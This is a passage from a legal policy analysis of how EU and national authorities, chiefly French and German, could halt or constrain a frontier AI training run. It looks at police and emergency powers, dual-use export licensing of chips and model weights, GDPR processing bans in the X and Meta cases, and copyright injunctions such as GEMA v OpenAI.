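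A mayor also has general police powers, including in cases of grave or imminent danger, but would have a weaker legal case for using them to stop a training run. In *Commune de Saint-Denis* (2011), the Conseil d'État held that mayors could not use their general powers to regulate mobile phone masts, even by invoking the precautionary principle, because national authorities already had special powers over the masts. A developer would argue that the AI Act is a special regime of the same kind.

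Environmental law offers a less obvious route. Large data centres in France are usually "classified installations" because of their backup generators, batteries and cooling equipment. If such an installation turns out to present dangers that were unknown when it was approved, Article L. 514-7 of the Environment Code allows the government to suspend its operation until the operator has removed them. The regime protects public safety, among other interests, and in an emergency the government can skip the usual consultation. But the regime was written for fires, explosions and pollution. A court might well find that the danger from a model comes from software and not from the installation, which would make the suspension an improper use of the power.

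The prime minister can go further in exceptional circumstances, under a doctrine that the Conseil d'État developed during the First World War. In May 2024, the French government blocked TikTok throughout New Caledonia during riots there. On 23 May, about a week after the block began, the interim judge refused to lift it, and the government ended it on 29 May. On 1 April 2025, the Conseil d'État annulled the decision to block TikTok. It accepted that a prime minister can shut off an online service without specific statutory authority if events are serious enough, but only if no milder measure is immediately available, and only for the time needed to find one. The block failed this test because it had no fixed end and the government had not tried alternatives first.

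This precedent is encouraging for an official who needs a short halt. The government kept its block in place for as long as it needed to, and lost in court ten months after lifting it. A prime minister who wanted to obey the ruling could halt a run for a fixed period while experts worked out how to isolate the checkpoint. The main difficulty would be showing exceptional circumstances when there are no riots and the evidence of a threat consists of test results.

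Since a 2023 reform, the Defence Code also allows the government to requisition people, property and services by decree in the Council of Ministers. The government can do this only when there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, the country's territory or the continuity of its institutions. This power is broader than the one in the German requisition law because the threat need only be foreseeable. The government would have to show that it needs control of the data centre to counter the threat, but once it had control, it could decide what the computers run.

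An order in France normally takes effect at once, and a lawsuit does not suspend it. The developer can ask a judge for urgent protection of a fundamental freedom, such as the freedom to run a business, and the judge must rule within 48 hours. The infringement must be serious and *manifestly* unlawful, which is hard to show when the law is this unsettled. The developer can also use a slower procedure, which has no fixed deadline and typically takes a few weeks. There, the developer must show urgency and serious doubt about the order's legality.

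### Speed, and the problem of knowing

Under the optimistic timetable for the Commission, evaluators report a serious risk on day 56 and the Commission requests a pause on day 70. A prefect or a German public-order office with the same evidence could sign an order on day 57 and enforce it the same day. The developer would have used 57 per cent of the planned computation instead of 70 per cent.

But the national authority probably would not have that evidence. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission rather than the police, and neither a mayor's office nor a prefecture can evaluate a frontier model. A national order would realistically begin with a whistleblower, an intelligence report, an incident with victims, or a warning from the Commission.

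A national parliament can also act much faster than the EU. The French government presented its emergency law on Covid-19 on 18 March 2020, and the law was in force within a week. A law proposed on day 60 of the example run and passed at that speed would take effect with about a third of the computation left. Such a law could also authorise precautions against a suspected danger, which the German general clause does not. Germany's constitution forbids laws that restrict fundamental rights in a single case only, so a German law would have to apply generally, for example to every run above a set amount of computation.

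A general law of this kind would raise the dispute over recital 1. It may also be delayed, because Directive (EU) 2015/1535 requires states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules on products and online services and normally to postpone them for three months. It is debatable whether a ban on training is such a rule, and there is an exception for urgent and unforeseeable threats to public safety. A government should notify the draft and invoke the exception, because courts can refuse to apply a rule that a state failed to notify as required.

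### Free movement and the Charter

A national order can restrict free movement if the case has a link to another Member State, such as a Dutch developer with a subsidiary in Frankfurt or a French data centre that rents its computers to a Swedish company. National law alone would govern a case with no such link, but frontier training rarely stays within one country.

The Court of Justice has already reviewed an order based on a general German danger clause. In 1994, the city of Bonn banned a laser game in which players shot at each other, because it considered simulated killing an affront to human dignity. The operator, Omega, used equipment and a game concept from a British company and argued that the ban restricted the freedom to provide services. In *Omega* (2004), the Court upheld the ban. It held that a state can restrict services on public policy grounds if they pose a genuine and sufficiently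 serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, even if other states tolerate the same activity. A developer therefore could not defeat a German order just by showing that France would allow the run.

The Court has been less deferential when the claimed threat was weak. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), Hungary had blocked the purchase of a company that quarried gravel, sand and clay, citing the security of supply for its construction industry. The Court did not accept that the purchase posed a sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest. A government that stopped a foreign-owned training run mainly to help a domestic competitor would also lose, because purely economic aims cannot justify such a restriction.

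The order must also be proportionate. A judge would first ask whether the order can work, because a developer that still has its checkpoint can continue training in another country. The authority should therefore secure the checkpoint as well as the computers, and might need the national export licensing office's help to keep copies from leaving the EU. The judge would then ask whether a milder measure would be enough, such as disconnecting the test environment from the internet. At €4.2 million a day, a 14-day pause would cost the developer about €59 million, which a court could accept if the danger is serious and the authority uses the time to investigate it.

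When a state restricts free movement, it must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, but the Court allows public authorities to limit this freedom in many ways. Article 13 may offer stronger protection. It provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and in 2020 the Court relied partly on academic freedom when it ruled against Hungary over the law that had driven the Central European University out of Budapest. Under Article 52, a restriction on either freedom must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate.

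A university training a model for research would benefit most from Article 13. In Germany, it could also rely on the constitution's guarantee of scientific freedom, which the state can restrict only to protect other constitutional values, such as life and health. A company training a commercial product could claim some of this protection, but a court would probably treat its case as mainly about business.

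The state may have to pay compensation even if its order is justified. In Ćapeta's opinion, a ban on using risky equipment limits the use of property without taking it away, so the company normally gets compensation only if its burden is disproportionately heavy. In June 2026, however, a Danish court ordered the state to pay the telecoms firm TDC NET US$12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment. The court found that the removal went beyond regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). That sum would cover less than three days of computing in the example run.

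## Using export licensing: the Dual-Use Regulation

A national order to stop a run achieves little if the developer can send its checkpoint abroad and continue there. Export licensing could prevent this, because a government can block an export from the EU without proving that the exporter has broken any rule. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* of the European Parliament and Council (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation. It covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and exporters need a licence for those on a common EU list. In 2024, Member States authorised exports worth €77.6 billion and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

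With one narrow exception, the Regulation cannot stop a run that stays inside the EU.

### What the Regulation controls

The articles of the Regulation, which appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, apply to five activities:

- **Export** includes sending goods out of the EU's customs territory. It also includes transmitting software or technology electronically to a destination outside that territory, or making it available to people there.
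- **Brokering** means arranging, from the EU, a sale or supply of dual-use items between two non-EU countries.
- **Technical assistance** covers repairs, training, advice and other technical services that someone provides from the EU into a non-EU country, or that an EU resident provides within one.
- **Transit** means the passage of non-EU items through the EU on their way elsewhere.
- **Transfer between Member States** needs a licence only for the most sensitive items, such as stealth technology, and for some shipments whose final destination is outside the EU.

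A training run in one Member State is none of these, because the computers and the checkpoints are in the same building and nothing crosses a border. A developer that already has its chips in Frankfurt, trains there and sells only to EU customers does not need a licence under the Regulation, however dangerous its model is.

Developers can divide a training run among several data centres, which have to exchange parameter updates throughout the run. If one were in Norway, which is outside the EU's customs territory, the developer would be sending updates out of the EU for the whole run, and would need a licence if they were a controlled item. Refusing the licence would probably only slow the run, because the developer could continue without the Norwegian site.

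### Who updates the list and who decides on licences

The Regulation rests on Article 207(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the common commercial policy. Only the EU may legislate in this field, and Member States may act only where EU law authorises them to. The Dual-Use Regulation authorises them to do a great deal:

| Power | Who holds it | Article |
|---|---|---|
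| Update the common control list | Commission | 17 and 18 |
| Grant or refuse a licence | Normally the Member State where the exporter is established | 12 and 16 |
| Suspend, modify or revoke a licence | The national authority | 16 |
| Require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use | The national authority | 4 |
| Ban or license the export of unlisted items for public security or human rights | Any Member State | 9 |
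| Require a licence on the basis of another state's list | The national authority | 10 |
| Hold a shipment at the border | The Member State it is leaving from | 21 |

Under Article 17, the Commission can change the list only in line with commitments that Member States have accepted in international export control groups. The most important of these groups for computing is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use items. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a change, and either can extend this period by another two months.

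This makes the list useless against a run in progress. A Council working party had a draft of the 2026 update on its agenda for 27 January, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The update entered into force 297 days later, on 20 November. That is nearly three times the length of the example run.

The Commission can act faster against a destination. A general export authorisation lets all exporters who meet its conditions send certain items to certain countries without an individual licence. In urgent cases, the Commission can remove a country from these authorisations immediately, and Parliament and the Council can object only afterwards. The Commission removed Russia in May 2022, as its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records. Exporters then apply to their national authorities for individual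 licences, so the Commission still does not decide on any export itself.

National laws supply the procedures. For example, Finland's *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024), published by the Ministry for Foreign Affairs, adds national obligations and powers to those in the Regulation. The competent authority is normally the one where the exporter is established, so if a German company trains a model in France, a German office decides whether the company may export it. France could still veto the export in some cases, because when an exporter applies for an individual licence for an item located in another Member State, that state has ten working days to make a binding objection. This rule does not apply to most exports to a group of close partners that includes the United States.

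A state has less influence if neither the exporter nor the item is located there. If Denmark believed that exporting a checkpoint from France would harm its essential security interests, it could ask France to refuse or revoke the licence. The two governments would have to consult for up to ten working days, but France could then approve the export anyway.

The Court of Justice has accepted this division of labour since at least *Werner* (1995), which arose when Germany refused to let a company export a vacuum furnace to Libya. The Court held that export controls belong to the common commercial policy even when their purpose is security, but that EU law allowed a state to restrict such an export to protect its public security. A refusal based on evidence about the recipient therefore has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A refusal meant only to pressure a developer over its domestic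 training would be harder to defend, because the considerations in Article 15 include international obligations, foreign and security policy, and the item's end use, all of which concern the export.

### The catch-all clause and national controls

Article 4 is known as the catch-all clause because it can apply to any dual-use item, including one that no list mentions. The exporter needs a licence once the national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for one of three uses:

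- work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military items that someone has exported from a Member State illegally.

The authority can impose this requirement by letter, so Article 4 is fast enough for a run in progress. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it and let the authority decide. Member States may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. The Flemish and Walloon Regions of Belgium do so, according to a European Commission notice (2026).

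Article 4 depends on how someone intends to use the item. Even if the day-60 checkpoint could explain how to make a nerve agent, that ability alone would not be enough for Article 4 to apply. But if the authority had evidence that the foreign recipient worked for a chemical weapons programme, it could require a licence the same day and then refuse to grant it.

Article 9 is broader and allows a Member State to prohibit or license exports of unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or for human rights considerations. A government could use it to control exports of all models trained above a certain amount of computation. The government must notify the Commission and the other Member States without delay and give precise reasons, but it does not need their approval.

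National law determines how quickly a government can do this. Under section 6 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the economics ministry can restrict a single transaction to avert a danger to, among other things, the country's essential security interests. The order lapses after six months unless the government adopts a regulation to the same effect, but the example run is much shorter than that.

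Under Article 10, a Member State can use another state's national list once the Commission has published it. The Commission published a new compilation of these lists in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). If the Netherlands put an item on its list, a German authority could require a licence for the same item, but only after informing the exporter that it might be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. This is quicker than changing the common list, but no state is required to act.

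### Chips, computers and software on the EU list

The EU began to control a wider range of advanced computing equipment in November 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the entire list. An official overview, *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), shows these additions, among others:

| Entry | What it covers |
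|---|---|
| 3A501.a.16 | Certain integrated circuits |
| 4A507 | Computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain those circuits |
| 3B501 | Chip-making equipment, including machines for lithography, etching and deposition |
| 3D507 | Software that extracts the standard layout data of a chip |
| 3E505 | Technology for making chips with a recent type of transistor |
| 4A506 | Quantum computers |

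According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the new chip controls cover advanced computing circuits, such as those that users can reconfigure after manufacture. Whether an entry covers a particular AI chip depends on the chip's technical parameters, so an official has to compare its data sheet with the current text. The list covers used goods as well as new ones, so a developer cannot avoid it by exporting chips already used for training.

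The 2026 update added more integrated circuits to entry 3A501 and more chip-making equipment to 3B501, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions advanced computing circuits and electronic assemblies among the new items.

Controls on chip-making equipment could affect AI training more than any other entry, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But these controls take years to have an effect, because refusing to export a machine reduces only the number of chips that factories abroad can make later. It does not affect the 90,000 chips that the example run already uses.

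### Whether any list covers model weights

Model weights (a model's parameters) do not appear in the entries added in 2025 or in the main 2026 additions that AEB describes, so the EU list probably does not control the weights of a general-purpose model as such. The United States showed that such an entry is possible when it listed the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but four months later it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

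An authority could still try to fit a model into an existing entry. The list controls technology "required" for developing or producing controlled goods, and an authority could argue that this covers a model that is good at designing advanced chips. That argument would be hard to make if the model can also write contracts and translate novels, because the list limits "required" to the part of the technology that is *peculiarly* responsible for the controlled performance.

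Specialised models are more likely to fall under a control entry. Entry 2D352, for example, covers software specially designed for certain machines that assemble or synthesise DNA, if the software can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. A model trained specifically to run such a machine might meet that description.

The list also exempts software and technology in the public domain, so it would not normally apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. Another exemption, for basic scientific research, covers only technology and excludes work aimed primarily at a practical goal, so a company training a commercial product could hardly rely on it.

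Before concluding that a developer is free to export its weights, an official should also check the latest compilation of national lists. If even one Member State listed weights, the others could use Article 10.

### The example run, flow by flow

| What crosses the border | Is a licence needed? | What a refusal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arriving from outside the EU | Not under the EU Regulation, but perhaps from the exporting country | The exporting country could prevent the run |
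| Chips leaving the EU | Yes, if they are on the list, though a general authorisation may cover them | Keep the chips in the EU |
| A checkpoint or code sent to a data centre or staff abroad | Probably only under Article 4 or national controls | Keep the run in the EU |
| Remote use of an EU data centre by a foreign customer | Usually not for the computation | Usually nothing, but it could stop a run linked to weapons |
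| Technical help with a run abroad | Only for the weapons and military uses in Article 4, unless national law adds more | Deprive the run of some expertise |

#### Chips

The Regulation does not control imports, so no EU licensing office can stop 90,000 chips from reaching the data centre. The United States might be able to, since American companies design most of the chips for frontier training and US export rules can apply even to chips made in Taiwan. Once the chips are in the EU, the developer can normally move them from a warehouse in Rotterdam to a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence.

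If a German authority stops the run and the developer decides to ship its chips abroad, the developer then needs a licence for any chip on the list. For some destinations, it may already have one. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, one of the EU's general authorisations covers exports to ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Japan. A national authority can bar a company from using these authorisations only if it reasonably suspects that the company cannot comply with them or with export control law.

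#### Checkpoints and code

A developer that can rent chips abroad does not need to ship its own. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in less than half an hour. Sending the file outside the EU is an export, even if the recipient is an office of the same company, and so is letting staff in Singapore download it from Frankfurt. The list probably does not cover the file, so the developer would need a licence only if an authority has used Article 4 or a Member State has imposed its own control.

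An authority that stops a run should therefore ask for an export ban on the checkpoint at the same time, and both orders should be ready before the developer learns of either. In Germany, the public-order office could order the halt while the economics ministry restricted the export. Article 28 also requires Member States to ensure that their authorities have powers to gather information on transactions in dual-use items. These powers may include entering an exporter's premises.

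Even a perfect export ban would not stop the developer from sending the checkpoint from Frankfurt to a data centre in Finland and continuing the run there, because transfers between Member States normally need no licence. Germany could require one if it knew that the final destination was outside the EU, but not if the developer meant to finish the run in Finland. In that case, the German government would have to persuade Finland to issue its own order to stop training.

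#### Foreign customers

The data centre's owner needs no export licence to rent its computers to a company from outside the EU that runs the training remotely. The chips stay where they are, and the Regulation's definition of an export covers goods, software and technology but not computing power.

Downloading the finished weights would be an export. If the customer has no establishment in the EU, the Regulation may treat the data centre's owner as the exporter, because the owner is the contracting party in the EU. Unlike the AI Act, the Regulation can therefore apply to the owner. The authority could write to the owner under Article 4 to require a licence for the download, but the customer could still complete the training.

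The rules on technical assistance provide the narrow exception. Under Article 8, a company needs a licence to provide technical services into a non-EU country if the services relate to listed items and the authority has told it that those items may be intended for a use in Article 4. For example, if a foreign nuclear weapons programme secretly rented the data centre, and the data centre's computers fell under entry 4A507, the authority could argue that operating and maintaining them for this customer is a technical service. If it refused the licence, the owner would have to stop serving the customer, and the training run in the EU would end.

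A court might find that renting out a machine is not technical assistance, although the definition includes "any other technical service". Even if it is, Article 8 would not restrict rentals to most frontier developers, because they are not building weapons for an embargoed country and the article exempts assistance to the United States and the EU's other close partners.

#### Technical help abroad

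The same exemption applies to variant D, the American run. Engineers from a European company need no licence under Article 8 to help with the training, whether they travel to the United States or advise by telephone. If the run took place in a country outside the exempt group, the authority could intervene only if it suspected one of the uses in Article 4, unless national law went further. If the developer then lost its European advisers, it would probably look for others.

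#### Military models and foreign sales

Variant C, the model for a defence ministry, might also come under the separate rules for military goods, whose export each Member State licenses under its own law, following common EU criteria. If the contractor trains the model in the ministry's own country, the contractor exports nothing. If the ministry is foreign, the exporting country's government could refuse to license the delivery, which might persuade the contractor to abandon the run.

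The threat of losing exports is weaker in variant A, where only €400 million of the expected €2 billion in revenue comes from outside the EU. If an export ban eliminated all €400 million, the developer would still have €1.6 billion, nearly four times the cost of the computation. It might lose less, because it could keep the weights in Frankfurt and let foreign customers send their questions there. It is unclear whether this would make the software "available" abroad, but the customers would receive only the model's answers.

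### Moving more control to the EU

The main argument for giving the EU more control has been about the list of controlled items. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia, a member, has blocked updates, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains. Several Member States responded with national lists, so the same machine could need a licence in one country but not in another.

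In January 2024, the Commission published a white paper on export controls. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* reports that the white paper called for a way to add items that most members of an international group supported but a few had blocked. One possible route was the Commission's existing power under Article 17.

The Commission took that route in 2025. On 23 May, the Member States told it that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. In September, the Commission adopted the new list, which entered into force on 15 November, 176 days after the Member States' message. The 2026 update again included such commitments.

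An exporter might challenge these additions. Article 17 refers to commitments that states have accepted "as members of" the international groups, and the exporter could argue that a promise among EU governments does not qualify, especially since Cyprus does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Commission would answer that the article does not require the group as a whole to have adopted the commitment. Either way, the method has so far relied on the agreement of all 27 governments, so they have kept control of the list.

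Supporters of central control also point to pressure from abroad. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports that the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China under US pressure, and that the Commission wants to prevent Member States from facing such pressure alone. It also quotes Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, who called the 2025 step "vital for the economic security of European companies".

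National governments still decide on export licences, and the Regulation suggests why they would want to keep that power. Article 15 requires them to consider their own foreign and security policy, and Article 4 allows them to withhold information about a licence requirement from the Commission if it is too sensitive. A decision often depends on what an intelligence service knows about the buyer, which governments are reluctant to share. They probably also want to keep their influence over companies that matter to their economies. National security remains their responsibility under the treaties, so they would also have a legal argument for keeping licensing national.

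The next opportunity to change the Regulation is the European Commission's evaluation of the whole text. The Commission invited comments until 15 October 2026 through its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. As of early December 2026, it was still evaluating the Regulation, and it has until September 2028 to report its findings.

Reform could improve the weakest parts of the system. If the common list covered the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a developer would need a licence before sending a checkpoint abroad, and the authorities would no longer have to discover the planned export in time. If the Commission decided on licences, a company could not gain by being established in a more lenient Member State.

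Neither change would turn training into an export. The developer in variant A could still run its computers in Frankfurt for all 100 days, and would not need a licence until it wanted to send the weights out of the EU.

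## Using data protection and copyright orders

European authorities have already interrupted the use of data for AI training, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Unlike export licensing, the GDPR applies during training, even if nothing leaves the EU and the developer never plans to sell the model. Copyright holders can seek a similar order through an injunction. But both kinds of order concern particular data, so a developer that can do without that data can usually keep training.

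### The power to ban processing

Under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, a data protection authority can impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing, including a ban. Processing covers almost anything a company does with personal data, such as collecting it, storing it or training a model on it. The authority can also order the company to erase data. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

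The data protection authority can only stop training that breaches the GDPR. Disputes about training are usually over "legitimate interest", the legal ground most developers rely on. It allows a company to process personal data without consent if the company needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose.

Italy's data protection authority used its power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. It could act alone because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after giving users more information and a way to object.

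A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it is based, known as the lead authority. For X and Meta, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The other national authorities can object to its draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles disputes. This process is too slow to stop a run in progress. A 2025 regulation on cross-border cases, which applies from April 2027, normally gives the lead authority 15 months to investigate and propose a decision.

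Article 66 provides a faster route in exceptional circumstances. An authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can bypass the lead authority and impose a measure on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, used this route to ban Meta's behavioural advertising on 14 July 2023. The Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area (EEA) on 27 October.

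Under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the Irish regulator can also ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing if the regulator considers the matter urgent.

### The cases against X and Meta

| Case | Order sought | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish regulator against X, August 2024 | Suspension or ban on using X users' data to train AI | X suspended the use of some posts, then gave it up permanently | 27 days from the application to the end of the case |
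| Irish regulator and Meta, June 2024 | None | Meta postponed training on European users' posts | 335 days |
| Consumer association against Meta, Cologne, May 2025 | Ban on using public Facebook and Instagram posts | Refused | 11 days from application to judgment |
| Hamburg regulator and Meta, May 2025 | Suspension in Germany for up to three months | Regulator dropped the procedure | No interruption |
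| Dutch foundation against Meta, Schleswig, August 2025 | Ban on using certain customer data | Refused for lack of urgency | No interruption |

#### X

X began using the public posts of its European users on 7 May 2024 to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Irish regulator went to court on 8 August. This was the first time any lead authority had taken such action, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The regulator claimed that X had refused to stop using the data or to delay the next version of Grok, but X denied the claims, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

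X asked for an adjournment and argued that the "draconian" orders could prevent it from running its platform in Europe. The judge was reluctant to adjourn because X had not introduced a specific opt-out until mid-July and a technical mistake had kept it from some users. The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data* reports that the judge made the adjournment conditional on an undertaking, so X had to stop using the posts before anyone had decided whether it had broken the law.

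The undertaking covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September, X made the undertaking permanent and told the court it had already deleted the data. The Data Protection Commission (2024) welcomed the result, but no court ruled on whether the training was lawful. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into the same practice in April 2025.

The settlement has an obvious weakness for anyone hoping to stop a run. X did not have to delete models it had already trained on the posts, as the law firm RPC's *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok* points out. xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the first undertaking. X also told the court it had used less than 0.001 per cent of European users' public posts, so it probably gave up very little.

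#### Meta

Meta planned to start training on the public posts of its adult European users on 26 June 2024. Although nobody had issued an order, it postponed the training after meeting the Irish regulator on 13 June, according to *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), a press release from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI).

The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models. The Board took 104 days, from 4 September to 17 December, and accepted that legitimate interest can justify training on personal data. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), Meta added a right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. The Irish regulator let the plan proceed but asked for a report by October 2025 (Stieffatre, *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training*).

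The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied to the Cologne Higher Regional Court on 12 May 2025 to stop the training before its new start date of 27 May. The court heard the case on 22 May and dismissed it the next day. The judgment, which the association published, rests on a summary review, as is normal in interim proceedings. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training, that it could not achieve the same result with less data, and that users could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts private.

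The court had more difficulty with Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, unless an exception applies. The judges accepted that Meta's training data would include sensitive information that users had posted about other people. But they held that, where a developer does not target such information, the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks for the information to be removed. They left open whether the main proceedings would require a reference to the Court of Justice.

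According to the privacy group noyb, the Cologne hearing revealed that the Hamburg authority had begun an urgency procedure under Article 66. The procedure could have stopped Meta from training on historical user data in Germany for up to three months (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*). Hamburg dropped it on 27 May after consulting the other German authorities. The authority wanted a consistent European approach, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order against initiating*. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, told Computer Weekly that he still thought the training should stop and expected the Court of Justice to decide the matter.

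SOMI, a Dutch foundation, also failed to get an emergency order in Schleswig on 12 August 2025, 77 days after Meta began training on the posts. Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie* gives lack of urgency as the reason. German courts often refuse interim orders to claimants who wait too long, so anyone challenging a run should apply as soon as the developer announces it.

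### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed easing the GDPR's rules on AI training. The proposal, which is separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026, would confirm that legitimate interest can cover AI development. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to remove it.

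The proposal does not change authorities' power to ban processing under Article 58(2)(f) or the urgency procedure in Article 66, but it would make it harder to show that ordinary training breaches the GDPR. An official should check how far the proposal has advanced before basing an order on Article 9.

### What a copyright injunction can forbid

Only copyright holders and their representatives can apply for a copyright injunction. A government worried that a model is dangerous could not apply for an injunction unless it owned the copyright in works in the training data.

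Copying a protected work normally requires permission, but the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for mining, unless the rightholder has reserved this use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. In December 2025, a photographer lost an appeal in Hamburg against LAION, which compiles image data for AI training, partly because the website's reservation was not machine-readable.

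A rightholder can therefore ask a court to forbid a developer from copying works that carry a valid reservation or that the developer took from an unlawful source. But the rightholder may know nothing about the training data until the run is over, because the AI Act requires only providers to publish a summary of a model's training content.

EU copyright law also allows injunctions against intermediaries whose services others use to infringe copyright. A data centre that hosts the training data might count as one, although it is not an operator under the AI Act. But a court would normally order it to block or remove the infringing copies, a much narrower measure than cutting the power.

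#### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won most of its case on 11 November 2025. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of the Munich Regional Court, distinguishes two stages. In the first, a developer copies works to assemble the training data, which the mining exceptions can cover. In the second, the model trains on the data. If the model memorises a work so that simple questions can retrieve it, the court considers the model itself to contain a copy, which the exceptions do not cover.

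The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its chatbot's answers and in its language models, as it had done in models 4 and 4o. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The order does not forbid training as such, but the court said that the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation. That reasoning could make many training runs unlawful if applied to a whole training set.

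This is not settled law. The judgment lists an appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court but no decision on it. An English court had reached a different conclusion a week earlier in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that an image model's parameters did not store copies of the works used in training.

#### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice may settle part of this in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). A Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced its articles, and a Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot involves copying and whether the mining exception covers it. The reference reached the Court on 3 April 2025. The law firm Hengeler Mueller, which represents Google, expected Advocate General Maciej Szpunar to deliver his opinion on 3 September 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*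 dates the opinion to 3 November and lists the case as still under deliberation.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Szpunar found that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves and reuses press articles in real time. That finding concerns the use of a finished model. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) recognises that the Court's judgment could still define when training is lawful, but urges caution and calls the reference "factually murky". A judgment about one publisher's articles might therefore offer little guidance on training in general.

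### Why training can continue without the data

Suppose an authority bans the developer in variant A, which trains in the EU for the EU market, from using social media posts that make up 2 per cent of its training data. When the order takes effect on day 60, the developer removes the posts from the remaining data and replaces them with other text. The model may be slightly worse at European slang, but the training run never has to stop.

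A data order may have little effect on the computation. The Irish regulator delayed Meta's use of European posts for 335 days, but Meta continued to develop frontier models. During the pause, it released Llama 3.1, which it had trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It released Llama 4 in April 2025.

A wider order is conceivable. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 can prohibit the processing of the whole dataset. Text copied from the open web almost certainly contains sensitive data. If the Court rejected the Cologne court's narrow reading, an authority could try to ban the processing of an entire web dataset, and a developer without substitute data would have to stop training. The Cologne judges saw this consequence and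 reasoned that the EU could hardly have meant to make large-scale training impossible while declaring that it wanted to lead the world in trustworthy AI. A higher court would probably also try to avoid that result.

The developer's location also matters. The GDPR covers variants A and B because the developer trains in the EU. It could also affect variant D, the American run, if a European subsidiary controlled the data, as X's and Meta's Irish companies did. It would have less effect on an American developer that collected its own data from the web. The GDPR may not apply to variant C, the defence ministry's model, because it excludes national security activities. Copyright law is territorial, so an EU court would normally have to leave copying in the United States to American law. The Munich court could act against OpenAI's models partly because OpenAI also ran them on servers in Germany.

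### Whether removing the data can force a restart

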